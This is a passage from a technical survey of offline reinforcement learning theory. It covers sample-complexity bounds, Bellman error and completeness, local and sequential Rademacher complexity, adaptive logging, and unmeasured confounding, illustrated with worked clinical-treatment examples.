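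V̂(π) − V(π) = Σₛ [d̂₁(s) − d₁(s)] V₁(s) + Σₜ Σ_{s,a} d̂ₜ^π(s, a) Σ_{s′} [P̂ₜ(s′ | s, a) − Pₜ(s′ | s, a)] Vₜ₊₁(s′)

where t runs from 1 to T − 1 in the second sum. Suppose the log gives 0.92 instead of 0.90 as the chance that a well patient on A stays well between the third and fourth visits. Under "always A", 78% of patients are well at the third visit, so the model moves 1.6% of patients from ill to well. Being well at the fourth visit is worth 0.166 more in total reward than being ill, and the estimate rises by 0.0026.

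For a policy π fixed in advance, each stage's error has mean zero given the records up to that stage, so the variances add. Their sum is at most 1/(n d_m) times the variance of the total reward under π. If the reward at each stage is between 0 and 1, that variance is at most T²/4. The error is therefore at most of order T/√(n d_m), and on the order of T²/(d_m ε²) trajectories are enough to bring it below ε. Noise in the estimated rewards adds an error of at most the same order.

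Yin and colleagues bound the error for all policies at once, using the fact that the error in the estimated transition probabilities, P̂ − P, does not depend on the policy. They keep the same number N of records for each stage, state and action, and group them into N independent bundles. Replacing one bundle changes the largest error across policies by at most 2T²/N, so McDiarmid's inequality limits how far that error is likely to exceed its average.

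They call this average a "Rademacher-type complexity" because it takes the place of 2 Radₙ(Π) in the usual theorem, but the proof uses no random signs. It applies Bernstein's inequality to each estimated transition probability. Probabilities above 1/S, where S is the number of states, have a small relative error, and those below 1/S have a small absolute error. Since Vₜ is at most T and the visit frequencies add up to 1, each stage contributes at most about T√(S/(n d_m)) for every policy simultaneously. Summing over the stages gives T²√(S/(n d_m)), where the number of states takes the role of the VC dimension.

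This result is close to the older simulation lemma of Kearns and Singh, which bounds the error for any policy by T² times the largest total error in a transition distribution. Yin and colleagues calculate that the lemma requires T⁴S²/(d_m ε²) trajectories, a factor of S more than their theorem. They allow each of the S probabilities an error of 1/√(n d_m), but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality these errors add up to only about √(S/(n d_m)), so the lemma also gives T⁴S/(d_m ε²), matching the theorem. The larger improvements over the lemma are for smaller sets of policies.

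### How many trajectories are enough

The formulas below omit constants and logarithms. The last two columns assume two states, d_m = 0.2, rewards between 0 and 1 at each stage, and an allowed error of a tenth of the largest possible value.

| Policies to evaluate | Trajectories | T = 10 | T = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with trajectory weights and two actions chosen by coin toss | 2^T × T²/ε² | 102,400 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
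| One, with the plug-in estimate | T²/(d_m ε²) | 500 | 500 |
| Those close to the best policy in the estimated model | T³/(d_m ε²) | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| All deterministic policies | T³S/(d_m ε²) | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| All policies, including random ones | T⁴S/(d_m ε²) | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Lower bound for all deterministic policies | T³/(d_m ε²) | 5,000 | 15,000 |

The row for deterministic policies follows from the bound for one policy. With K actions there are K^(ST) such policies, and making the bound hold for all of them at once multiplies the squared error by about the logarithm of their number, ST ln K. Massart's lemma has the same logarithmic factor.

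The bound for policies near the estimated optimum avoids the factor S. The optimal values in the estimated model from stage t + 1 onwards depend only on later transitions, so they are independent of the errors in P̂ₜ, and a concentration inequality for this single function is enough. The bound also covers other policies whose estimated values are within √T/S of the optimal ones in every state and at every stage, because the difference is then too small to matter. This class of policies depends on the data, but it contains the policy that value iteration finds. Planning in the estimated model therefore needs only about T³/(d_m ε²) trajectories to find a policy with regret below ε.

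Yin and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. Their proof embeds many multi-armed bandit problems in one family of decision processes, so a method that evaluated every policy accurately would solve all of them. The upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors for learning a good policy, but they differ by a factor of S for evaluating all deterministic policies and by a factor of TS for evaluating all policies.

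Their simulation tests how the error grows with the horizon T. The process has two states and two actions. One action keeps the current state. The other leads to each state with probability ½ from one starting state, and with probabilities ¼ and ¾ from the other. These roles change from stage to stage, as do the rewards, which are ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. The logged actions in 2,048 trajectories were chosen by coin toss. The error for one fixed policy grew in proportion to T, and the regret of the planned policy grew like T^1.5, as the theory predicts.

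Computing the worst-case deviation directly was infeasible, because even ten stages allow about a million deterministic policies. Yin and colleagues plotted the regret instead, which bounds the deviation only from below, since the deviation is at least half the regret. The experiment used only two states, so it gives no evidence about the dependence on the number of states, S.

### The Bellman error

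These results are of little use when there are many states. Ten yes-or-no measurements give 1,024 states, and with two actions d_m is at most 1/2,048. With T = 10 and ε = 1, the formula T³/(d_m ε²) then gives at least two million trajectories. An analyst can generalise across states by choosing from a class of functions that predict future reward.

The Bellman equation says what the correct prediction must satisfy. Let Q★ₜ(s, a) be the expected reward from stage t onwards after action a in state s, if all later decisions are optimal. Then

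Q★ₜ(s, a) = rₜ(s, a) + E[max over a′ of Q★ₜ₊₁(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state. Take any candidate f = (f₁, …, f_T), write Bfₜ₊₁ for the right-hand side with fₜ₊₁ in place of Q★ₜ₊₁, and set f_{T+1} to zero. The Bellman error of f is the average squared difference between its two sides over the logged states and actions:

BE(f) = (1/T) Σₜ E_μ[(fₜ − Bfₜ₊₁)²]

Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use this error as a stand-in for regret, much as classification replaces the number of mistakes by a smoother loss. Let π_f choose the action with the highest fₜ in each state. Its regret is at most the sum of two gaps. The first is how far f underestimates the optimal policy, and the second is how far it overestimates π_f. Following either policy from stage to stage turns its gap into a sum of T average Bellman differences, one per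 stage. The averages are over the states that policy visits, so moving to the logged states costs a factor of √C, where C is the largest ratio of any policy's visit frequency to the logged one. The result is

V(π★) − V(π_f) ≤ 2T √(C × BE(f))

With T = 10 and C = 5, guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 out of a possible 10 requires a Bellman error below 0.0005, which means a typical difference of about 0.02 per stage.

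### One next state or two

The average of (fₜ(s, a) − r − max fₜ₊₁(s′, a′))² over the log overestimates the Bellman error by the variance of the predicted value at the next state. Suppose the next state is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. The correct prediction, 0.5, is off by 0.5 every time, so the average squared error is 0.25 even though the Bellman error is zero. Minimising this average therefore favours functions that give all next states similar values.

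A second, independent draw of the next state from the same s and a removes the bias. Half the squared difference between the two predicted values has the variance as its mean. In the example, the two draws differ by 1 half the time, so the correction averages ½ × ½ = 0.25. After subtracting it, the estimate is unbiased for any f fixed in advance, and the ghost-sample argument applies to it as it does to any other average. Duan and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the function with the lowest corrected error satisfies

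BE(f̂) ≤ min over f of BE(f) + c T² √(ln(1/δ)/n) + c Σₜ [Radₙ(Fₜ) + Radₙ(V_Fₜ₊₁)]

where c is a constant, Fₜ is the class of functions for stage t, and V_Fₜ₊₁ contains the corresponding functions of the next state after maximising over actions. The theorem places no condition on the process or the logging policy, and the class may be far from Q★. Coverage enters only when one converts the Bellman error to regret.

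A simulator can draw a second next state from the same state and action, but a patient's record contains only one. Duan and colleagues show that Rademacher complexity then no longer limits the excess error. For any learning method and any S, there is a process with S states and a class of only two functions on which the expected Bellman error after n records exceeds the better function's by a constant times min{1, √S/n}. The learner therefore needs at least on the order of √S records, which is also about how many it takes before the same state begins to appear twice. For a state made up of 100 yes-or-no measurements, √S is about 10¹⁵.

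The process in this lower bound has only one action, so every policy has zero regret. The theorem shows that minimising the Bellman error is hard with single draws, but not that finding a good policy is hard.

### What completeness restores

Completeness requires that for every function in Fₜ₊₁, the class Fₜ contains a function close to its Bellman update, with a mean squared difference of at most η. Fitted Q-iteration can then use single draws. It is fitted Q-evaluation with the best next action in place of a given policy's, so each step regresses r + max f̂ₜ₊₁(s′, a′) on s and a. The next-stage function is already fixed, so the unwanted variance is the same for every candidate fₜ and does not affect which one wins. Duan and colleagues obtain

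BE(f̂) ≤ η + c Σₜ Radₙ(Fₜ) + c T² √(ln(T/δ)/n)

Completeness is an unusual condition because enlarging the function class can break it. If a function is added at stage t, the class at stage t − 1 must contain a function that approximates its Bellman update, the class at stage t − 2 must contain one that approximates that function's update, and so on. In ordinary classification, the only drawback of a larger class is its greater complexity.

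The minimax method requires a second function class, G, that contains good approximations of the Bellman updates. It subtracts from the squared error of f the smallest squared error that any function in G achieves on the same targets. With such a G, this smallest error is close to the variance that could otherwise be estimated from a second draw of the next state. The method's guarantee includes the Rademacher averages of both G and the class containing f.

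### Local Rademacher complexity

A Rademacher average of a whole class counts functions that the data would rule out at once. Local Rademacher complexity restricts it to functions near a reference function f₀:

Radₙ({f in F : E[(f − f₀)²] ≤ r})

A smaller r leaves less room to match the random signs. The critical radius r★ is the value of r at which the local average, or an upper bound on it that grows no faster than √r, equals r.

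For linear functions of d variables, the local average is at most √(2dr/n), so r★ = 2d/n. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, that is 0.002. Applying the bound repeatedly, ignoring constants, shows why this radius matters. If the learned function is within r = 1 of the best, the deviation in that region is at most √(0.002 × 1) = 0.045. The learned function must then be within 0.045, where the deviation is at most 0.009. The next rounds give 0.004 and 0.003, and they converge to 0.002. The average for the whole class, with values up to T = 10, would be 0.45.

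This works because of the squared loss. When completeness holds, a function's excess error equals its squared distance from the best function, and the variance of the difference between their losses is at most 16T² times that squared distance. The variance therefore goes to zero as the function approaches the best one. Athey and Wager's slices restrict policies in a similar way, but in general this improves only the constant. Two policies with almost the same value may still treat many patients differently, so the variance of their estimated difference in value need not shrink.

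For fitted Q-iteration, Duan and colleagues replace the earlier bound with

BE(f̂) ≤ η + c√(ηΔ) + cΔ, where Δ = T Σₜ r★ₜ + T² ln(T/δ)/n

| Class of value functions | Rademacher average | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|
| N functions | 2T√(ln N/n) | 2T ln N/n |
| Linear in d variables | T√(2d/n) | 2d/n |
| Linear in s of d variables | proportional to T√(s ln d/n) | proportional to s ln d/n |
| Kernel with eigenvalues falling like 1/i² | of order n^(−1/2) | of order n^(−2/3) |

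The first row holds when n is larger than ln N. The third row assumes normally distributed variables that are not too strongly correlated. The last row follows from the general kernel formula.

Regret depends on the square root of the Bellman error, so it also falls faster. If the error falls like n^(−1/2), regret falls like n^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as much data. If the error falls like 1/n, halving regret takes only four times as much. The local bound thus gives value-based learning the same n^(−1/2) rate as policy search. For linear functions, it requires on the order of T⁴Cd/ε² trajectories. With a separate parameter for each state and action, d is SK, so the general theory requires up to TSK times as many trajectories as the result of Yin and colleagues.

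### Doing without completeness

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to weaken completeness while keeping the fast rates. The clearest example is *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026), which estimates state weights for one policy at a time in a process with discount factor γ. Fitted Q-evaluation can diverge because the Bellman update reduces errors as measured on the states the evaluated policy visits, while the regression minimises them on the logged states and can enlarge the errors the update reduced.

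Their method, FORE, avoids this mismatch by fitting the weights instead of the values:

1. Give every logged state and action the weight 1.
2. Move the weighted data one step forward under the judged policy, and mix the result with the starting distribution in proportions γ and 1 − γ.
3. Fit a new weight function to the result, choosing the closest member of the class in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and repeat.

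Moving two distributions forward through the same process cannot increase the divergence between them, and mixing both with the same starting distribution multiplies that divergence by at most γ. The fitting step uses the same divergence, so it does not undo this reduction. The class therefore only has to contain the true weights, not the updates of every candidate.

The theorem bounds the remaining divergence by a term that shrinks with each iteration, an approximation error, and a statistical error of order r★²/(1 − γ)², up to logarithms. Here r★ is the critical radius, measured as a distance instead of a squared distance, so r★² is comparable with the radii in the table. The order of r★² is d ln n/n for linear log-weights and n^(−2k/(2k+d)) for functions of d variables with k derivatives, provided k exceeds d/2. The error in the policy's value scales as the square root of the divergence,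 so it falls like n^(−1/2) in the linear case.

With γ = 0.9 and 10,000 records, about 180 iterations make the first term negligible. The constant, however, grows as an unspecified power of the largest weight the class allows. When the log does not cover some states, a variant counts only the reward collected before the policy first reaches one of them. If rewards are never negative, this gives a lower bound on the value. A doubly robust score can also combine the fitted weights with a value model.

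The earlier *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) keeps an existing value model and adjusts only its scale, so that among states with the same predicted value, the average of the reward plus the discounted next prediction equals that value. Because the adjustment is a function of one variable, it converges at one-dimensional rates however complicated the state is. It requires neither completeness nor a correct model, but it cannot separate states that the original model gave the same value.

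Other papers keep completeness or replace it with other conditions. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, study logs in which some rewards are missing for reasons related to their size, as when patients who feel worse skip a questionnaire. They reconstruct the missing rewards from the next state and use a minimax estimate to avoid second draws. Their analysis uses critical radii, but it assumes that the ratio of the judged policy's action probabilities to the logging policy's is at most 1 + a/t^α at stage t, with α above 1. With a = 1 and α = 2, the ratio may be 2 at the first stage but only 1.01 at the tenth. A deterministic policy judged on coin-toss data has a ratio of 2 at every stage, so it meets the condition only if a exceeds T, and the constant in their bound is then larger than e^(T/2).

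Critical radii also appear in settings further from the trial. *Continuous-time reinforcement learning* (2026) uses one for each of its two function classes and shows that, in many examples, these radii match the best possible rates up to logarithmic factors. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) bounds the critical radius through local Rademacher complexity, with a more refined proof than earlier work. The bound for a new task in *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) still uses the Rademacher average of the whole class.

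The coverage coefficient C may also be stricter than necessary. *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) uses a coefficient that compares only how much the candidate functions' errors matter for the judged policy's value with how large those errors are on the logged data. In one example, the logged actions never overlap with the policy's, so C is infinite, but every policy has the same value and there is nothing to learn. This coefficient gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds in terms of the pseudodimension.

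### When the log contains only the final outcome

All these methods need a reward at every stage, but the two-visit trial, like many medical records, has only a total. Ren and Xie (2026) study this case in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They fit a model of the unseen stage rewards to the recorded totals, then learn a policy by maximising a pessimistic estimate, assuming completeness for every candidate reward model. The method needs on the order of T⁴C/ε² trajectories, where C now measures coverage of the best policy only. They prove that the factor T⁴ is unavoidable, even when transitions are deterministic and C is at most 2. Learning from totals therefore takes about T times as many trajectories as Yin and colleagues' analysis requires for planning with stage rewards.

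The growth becomes exponential again if the objective is not a sum over stages. Suppose a treatment plan succeeds only if every stage succeeds, and the log records only overall success. Ren and Xie prove that any learner may then need on the order of 2^T trajectories, again with deterministic transitions and good coverage. As in the K^T lower bound, a failure does not show which action was wrong. If a coin toss chose between two actions at each stage, each action appears in half the records at its stage, so the state weights never exceed 2. However, weighting states can recover a policy's value only when that value is a sum over stages.

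## What if the logged trajectories are dependent, or the reasons for past decisions went unrecorded?

Every bound so far assumes that the trajectories are independent draws from one distribution and that the value estimate for a fixed policy is unbiased. Adaptive logging violates the first assumption. Many trials and recommender systems update their logging policy as results arrive, so later patients in a trial, for example, more often get the treatment that has worked. Missing information about the reasons for past decisions or a change in the population violates the second.

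### Where the swap fails

Suppose patients arrive one at a time, each receives treatment A or B once, and each treatment works half the time. The first patient receives A or B with probability 0.5 each. The second patient receives the same treatment with probability 0.9 if it worked for the first, and the other treatment with probability 0.9 if it failed.

Step 2 of the proof pairs each real trajectory with a ghost trajectory and swaps some of the pairs. Suppose the first real patient recovered on A and the second received A, while the first ghost patient recovered on B and the second received B. If only the first pair is swapped, the real data contain a recovery on B followed by treatment A, which the logging rule produces with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9. The ghost data contain a recovery on A followed by treatment B, which also has probability 0.1, so the original arrangement is 81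 times as likely as the swapped one. The coin tosses in Step 2 therefore change the distribution. Step 4 also relies on independence, so it fails too.

This problem does not arise for a policy fixed in advance. If the analyst divides by the probability in force when patient i was treated, the expected value of g_π(τᵢ) given all earlier patients is still V(π). The errors then form a martingale difference sequence, meaning each has mean zero given the past. This works only if the system saved those probabilities at the time, because it used each version of the rule too briefly for anyone to estimate them later.

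### A ghost drawn afresh at each step

*Sequential Complexities and Uniform Martingale Laws of Large Numbers* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2013) extended symmetrisation to dependent data. The proof uses a tangent sequence as the ghost sample. Given the real trajectories τ₁, …, τᵢ₋₁, the ghost τ′ᵢ is independent of τᵢ and has the same distribution. In the example, if the first real patient recovered on A, the second ghost patient receives A with probability 0.9, whatever happened to the first ghost patient.

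Step 1 of the proof goes through as before, because the ghost estimate of each policy still averages out to V(π). The swaps now run backwards from the last pair:

1. Nothing follows the last pair, so swapping it leaves everything else alone. Toss a coin σₙ for it.
2. Replace the last pair with whichever two trajectories make the average over σₙ largest. The logging rule for patient n, which depended on the past, then drops out of the calculation.
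3. Pair n − 1 now has nothing after it that depends on it through the logging rule. Toss a coin for it, replace it with the worst two trajectories, and continue back to the first pair.

The worst choice for a later pair depends on how the earlier coins fell. A binary tree of depth n records these choices. Each node carries a possible trajectory, and the path goes right after heads and left after tails. Write zᵢ(σ₁, …, σᵢ₋₁) for the trajectory at the i-th node on the path. The sequential Rademacher complexity is

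Radₙˢᵉq(Π) = sup over trees z of E sup_π (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g_π(zᵢ(σ₁, …, σᵢ₋₁))

and, for any dependence between trajectories that leaves each conditional mean equal to V(π),

E sup_π [V̂(π) − V(π)] ≤ 2 Radₙˢᵉq(Π)

If all nodes at the same depth carry the same trajectory, the tree reduces to an ordinary dataset, so sequential Rademacher complexity is at least as large as the ordinary Rademacher average on any dataset. It is also a worst case over trees, so an analyst cannot estimate it by drawing random signs for the logged data. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari note a matching lower bound for the worst sequence of dependent data in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (2010).

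The condition on the means rules out some kinds of dependence. If one patient's recovery makes the next less likely to fall ill, as with an infectious disease, the mean of g_π changes over time. The inequality then bounds the distance between the estimate and the average of these means, which may not equal the policy's value.

### When the tree makes a simple class rich

The rule "treat if the blood test exceeds c" has VC dimension 1. Its ordinary Rademacher average for 1,000 patients was 0.025, but its sequential complexity is 0.5 for every n. Suppose test results lie between 0 and 1, every logged patient is treated, and the first node has the result 0.5. After heads, treating this patient improves the score, so c should be below 0.5, and the next node has the result 0.25. After tails, c should be at least 0.5, and the next result is 0.75. Each new result halves the range of thresholds that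 fit all the tosses so far, so some threshold always treats every patient whose toss came up heads and nobody whose toss came up tails. Its score is the share of heads, which averages 0.5.

Rakhlin and colleagues use threshold rules as their standard example of the gap between independent and sequential data. For sequential data, the Littlestone dimension replaces the VC dimension. It is the depth of the largest tree on which the class can match every sequence of coin tosses, and it is infinite for threshold rules. When it is a finite number d, a sequential form of Sauer's lemma limits the number of patterns to (en)^d, so the complexity falls like √(d ln n/n). *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) later removed the logarithm from the corresponding bound for online classification.

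The construction needs implausibly precise measurements, since 1,000 bisections take about 300 decimal places. If the laboratory reports only 1,000 distinct values, there are only 1,001 different rules, and the sequential form of Massart's lemma limits the complexity to 0.059. A smoother policy also helps because, according to Rakhlin and colleagues, functions with a limited slope around the threshold have a sequential complexity that shrinks to zero.

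Adaptive logging usually avoids the problem, because it influences which treatments patients receive but not which patients arrive. In *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, Zhan, Ren, Athey and Zhou therefore hold the patients' characteristics fixed and let the tree vary only in treatments, outcomes and logging probabilities. Two policies that choose the same action for a patient then have the same score for that patient on every branch, so the ordinary Hamming covering numbers also bound the sequential ones, and threshold rules remain a simple class.

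Their theorem covers one decision per patient. With several decisions, a patient's later measurements depend on earlier treatments, which the adaptive rule influences. One can still hold fixed what would happen to each patient under every sequence of treatments, as in a trajectory tree. If a single rule of VC dimension 5 makes all the choices for 1,000 patients, counting all 1,023 histories per patient in a ten-stage tree, instead of the 10 recorded ones, raises the bound for match indicators only from 0.29 to 0.36.

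### How fast may the logging probabilities shrink?

An algorithm that learns while treating patients gradually stops trying actions that seem poor. Let cᵢ be the minimum probability it must give each action for patient i. The regret depends on Σcᵢ, the expected number of patients who receive an action whose probability always stays at this minimum.

The lower bound on worst-case expected regret that Zhan and colleagues prove, mentioned earlier, is

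(M/(8e³)) × min{⅓, √(d/Σcᵢ)}

where outcomes lie between −M and M and d is the Natarajan dimension. Their own method matches this rate up to logarithms. It computes a doubly robust score for each patient, with an outcome model fitted only to earlier patients, and then takes a weighted average of the scores. The best weights are proportional to cᵢ, since a small floor allows a noisy score. Scores have no fixed upper limit when the floors shrink, so the proof considers only datasets in which the sum of squared errors stays moderate. With the best weights, the chance of any other dataset is at most 2/Σcᵢ.

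The next table uses two treatments. Quadrupling the sum halves the regret bound, apart from logarithms.

| Floor for patient i | Sum after 10,000 patients | Patients needed to quadruple the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.5/√i | 99 | 158,000 |
| 0.5/i^0.9 | 7.8 | 380 million |
| 0.5/i² | 0.8 | No number is enough |

If the floor falls like i^(−α) with α below 1, the regret falls like n^((α−1)/2). If the floor falls faster than 1/i, the sum stays finite, and in the worst case the regret does not approach zero as n grows.

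An analyst who does not know the floors can weight all patients equally. If the floors are i^(−α), the bound still shrinks at the same rate, but its main term is multiplied by 1/√(1 − α²), which is 1.15 for α = ½ and 2.3 for α = 0.9. The constants are large with either weighting. With two actions, the best-weight bound has a leading factor of at least 100 × √2 × 30 = 4,243 times M, so the sum of the floors must exceed 4.5 million before the bound drops below 2M, the largest possible regret.

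In practice the choice of weights mattered little. Zhan and colleagues turned 82 classification datasets into treatment problems and logged decisions with Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. They kept these probabilities above a floor proportional to 1/√i. Average regret was 0.301 with the best weights and 0.313 with equal weights, though the best weights gave the lowest regret on 64 of the 82 datasets. Weights that fell like 1/i, which is too fast for the theorem to apply, gave 0.353.

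In a separate simulation, the logging algorithm used a linear model, but the outcomes were quadratic. Its regret fell much more slowly than the regret of decision trees learned from its data. The trees did better, even though their outcome model was also linear, because the weights corrected the model's errors.

The requirement on floors is stricter than necessary when the logging algorithm works well. The regret of the pessimistic learner in *Policy learning "without" overlap* depends only on how well the log covers the best policy. With adaptive logging, it falls like 1/√n if the probability of that policy's actions stays above a constant, however quickly the probabilities of other actions shrink. In the last row of the table, suppose the algorithm chooses the worse treatment with probability 0.5/i² and the better one otherwise. The worst-case sum is only 0.8, but the pessimistic learner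 still achieves the 1/√n rate. If the algorithm instead settles on the worse treatment by mistake, neither guarantee helps.

### Converging to the wrong value

The ghost-sample argument compares V̂(π) with its own expected value. The gap to the true value has two parts:

|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ |V̂(π) − E[V̂(π)]| + |E[V̂(π)] − V(π)|

Rademacher bounds limit the sampling error but not the bias, which does not depend on n. The regret bound grows by twice the largest bias of any policy in the class.

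Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, but the records omit severity. Doctors give treatment A to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, and treatment B to the rest.

| | Severe | Mild | True value | Limit of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward under A | 10 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Reward under B | 6 | 16 | 11 | 14 |

A is better by 4 for every patient. Half the patients in the records received A, so the analyst uses a logging probability of 0.5 for everyone. The estimate for A then converges to (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 20)/0.5 = 12, and the estimate for B converges to 14. With a million patients, the two-sided bound limits the sampling error of both estimates to 0.08 with 95% probability. But both estimates are off by 3, so the learner chooses B, the worse treatment.

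A doubly robust score does not help, because an outcome model fitted to the same records also predicts 12 for A and 14 for B. If a computer had instead assigned treatments and saved the probability it used for each patient, 0.8 or 0.2, dividing outcomes by those probabilities would give estimates of 15 and 11, even with severity missing. Adaptive logging with saved probabilities is therefore less harmful than a doctor's unrecorded judgement.

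### Limits on the strength of the hidden cause

One response is to assume a limit on how strongly the missing factor influenced treatment. Suppose severity multiplies or divides the recorded odds of receiving A by at most 4. The true probability then lies between 0.2 and 0.8 for every patient, and the true weight between 1.25 and 5. Trying all weights in that range that average 2 in each treatment group gives values from 11.25 to 15 for A and from 11 to 14.75 for B. These ranges contain the true values, but they overlap almost completely, and more data would not narrow them. The 2025 bound for unobserved confounding described earlier takes a similar approach.

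### Instruments and proxies

An instrument is a variable that affects the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose patients are randomly assigned to two doctors, one of whom gives treatment A to 60% of patients and the other to 40%. Their patients' average rewards are 13.4 and 12.6, respectively. Dividing the difference in rewards, 0.8, by the difference in treatment rates, 0.2, gives 4, the true advantage of A. This works because A's advantage is the same for every patient.

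Proxies are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden cause. Xu, Kanagawa and Gretton (2021), in *Deep Proxy Causal Learning and its Application to Confounded Bandit Policy Evaluation*, give the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise during the holidays because more people want to fly. Views of the reservation page and the cost of fuel can serve as proxies. The method needs one proxy, W, that depends on the hidden cause but not on the treatment, and another, Z, that has no effect on the outcome once the treatment and the hidden cause are held fixed.

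In the example, let W be a pain score taken before treatment, which is high for 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. Let Z be whether the patient came through the emergency department. The records of patients who received A might look like this:

| Route | Share with a high score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 0.82 | 11 |
| Other | 0.42 | 16 |

The analyst looks for a bridge function h, which assigns a number to each pain score so that its average in each row equals the average reward:

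0.82 × h(high) + 0.18 × h(low) = 11

0.42 × h(high) + 0.58 × h(low) = 16

The solution is h(high) = 8.75 and h(low) = 21.25. Half of all patients have a high score, so the value of A is the average of the two numbers, 15. This is correct, and the calculation doesn't use severity.

The estimate is more sensitive to errors when the proxy is weak. An error of 0.01 in the overall share of high scores moves the estimate by 0.125, but would move it by 0.5 if the score were high for 60% of severe patients and 40% of mild ones. Xu and colleagues fit the bridge function with neural networks, in two rounds of regression, and use it to evaluate new policies from confounded single-decision data. The conditions on the proxies concern an unrecorded variable, so they cannot be confirmed from the records alone.

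### A population that has changed

Even when the records are accurate, the patients in them may differ from those the policy will treat. Suppose treatment A is better than treatment B by 4 for mild patients and worse by 4 for severe ones, and the policy must give everyone the same treatment. In a hospital where 30% of patients are severe, A is better by 1.6 on average. In one where 70% are severe, it is worse by 1.6. If the records include severity and the analyst knows the new mix, multiplying each severe patient's score by 0.7/0.3 and each mild patient's by 0.3/0.7 corrects the estimate. The range B in the theorem grows by up to a factor of 2.3.

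If the new mix is unknown, Carranza and Athey minimise the largest regret over all mixtures of the populations in the data. With data from both hospitals, always giving A and always giving B each have a worst-case regret of 1.6. Choosing by coin toss has a regret of 0.8 in each hospital, and their algorithm searches over such random combinations of policies. Their bound is the smallest achievable worst-case regret, here 0.8, plus a term that vanishes as the data grow. If the target population is not one of the mixtures, the bound also depends on its distance from them.

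Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, study policies trained in one environment and used in another. They compare the reward an agent loses through imperfect actions in each environment and separate the difference into two parts. A Rademacher average bounds the part due to sampling. The part due to the changed environment grows with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The distance between transition probabilities is multiplied by T² × L × (L′ + 1), where T is the number of decisions, and L and L′ limit how sharply values and state distributions respond to changes. With ten decisions and both constants equal to 1, a distance of 0.01 adds 2 to the bound however many episodes the agent trained on. The proof also assumes independent training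 episodes, an assumption that fails if the agent updates its policy after each one.

Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, address both unmeasured confounding and differences between the logged and target populations. They combine several datasets, each of which identifies part of what the analyst needs to know about the target population, and use instruments and proxies to remove the confounding. They then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over all bridge functions that fit the data well enough. Their regret bound has separate terms for sampling, approximation, coverage and the shift between populations. For a single decision and linear function classes of fixed dimension, the bound shrinks at the rate 1/√n. That rate depends on a causal diagram that correctly specifies which variables influence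 which others, and which of these relationships differ between the populations.

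## How loose are the bounds, and when does held-out data do better?

The two-visit trial from Ye and colleagues meets every condition of the main theorem. Patients are independent, the analyst knows the logging probabilities, and every treatment sequence has a reasonable chance of appearing in the log, so any gap between the bound and the actual error comes from the proof. With 1,000 patients, the worst-case deviation stays below 3.7 in 95% of datasets. The theorem, with Massart's lemma for the complexity term, gives a bound of 14.0.

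### What each step of the proof costs

Symmetrisation bounds the average largest overestimate by twice the Rademacher average. In the trial with 1,000 patients, both averages are about 1.4, so the bound is about twice as large as it needs to be. It can't be much looser than this in any problem, because an inequality also holds in the reverse direction. Deriving that inequality uses Rad⁺, the version of the Rademacher average with an absolute value inside the supremum.

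1. Subtract each policy's value from its function and attach a random sign to each trajectory. This gives E sup_π |(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ [g_π(τᵢ) − V(π)]|.
2. Write V(π) as an average over a ghost sample. By Jensen's inequality, the quantity is at most E sup_π |(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ [g_π(τᵢ) − g_π(τ′ᵢ)]|.
3. Swapping a real trajectory with its ghost leaves the distribution unchanged, so dropping the signs changes nothing.
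4. Add and subtract V(π). The real and ghost samples each contribute at most the average worst-case deviation, E[Δ], so the total is at most 2E[Δ].

Putting the values back adds at most V_max/√n, where V_max is the highest value in the class, because the mean of n random signs has a typical size of 1/√n. The two directions together read

½ × [Rad⁺ₙ(Π) − V_max/√n] ≤ E[Δ] ≤ 2 Rad⁺ₙ(Π)

In the trial, the lower and upper bounds on the average worst-case deviation are 0.6 and 4.1, and its actual value is 1.8. Apart from the V_max/√n term, no other method of bounding this average can improve on the Rademacher bound by more than a factor of four.

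The contraction lemma replaces every trajectory's multiplier with the largest one. An AB patient's multiplier then goes from 43 to 167, and the bound on the Rademacher average rises from 1.4 to 2.7. The lemma doesn't loosen the bound when all multipliers are equal, as they are with coin-toss logging and equal rewards. The bound loosens more when the lemma is combined with a bound based only on the VC dimension, which ignores how rarely a policy matches the log. With ten coin-toss decisions, a deterministic policy matches one trajectory in 1,024, so the root mean square of its match indicator is 1/32. Using 1 instead makes the complexity term 32 times as large, or 16 times after recentring.

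McDiarmid's inequality then adds 7.2 to the bound to cover errors in either direction. It treats each term as if its standard deviation were half the range, which is 83.3 in the trial. The true standard deviation for AA, the most variable policy, is 59.5, so the loss is modest. With ten coin-toss decisions and rewards of 1, however, the two figures are 512 and 32. Talagrand's inequality, which Athey and Wager used, takes the variance into account, but in the trial, with the exact Rademacher average, it lowers the total bound only from 9.9 to 8.7.

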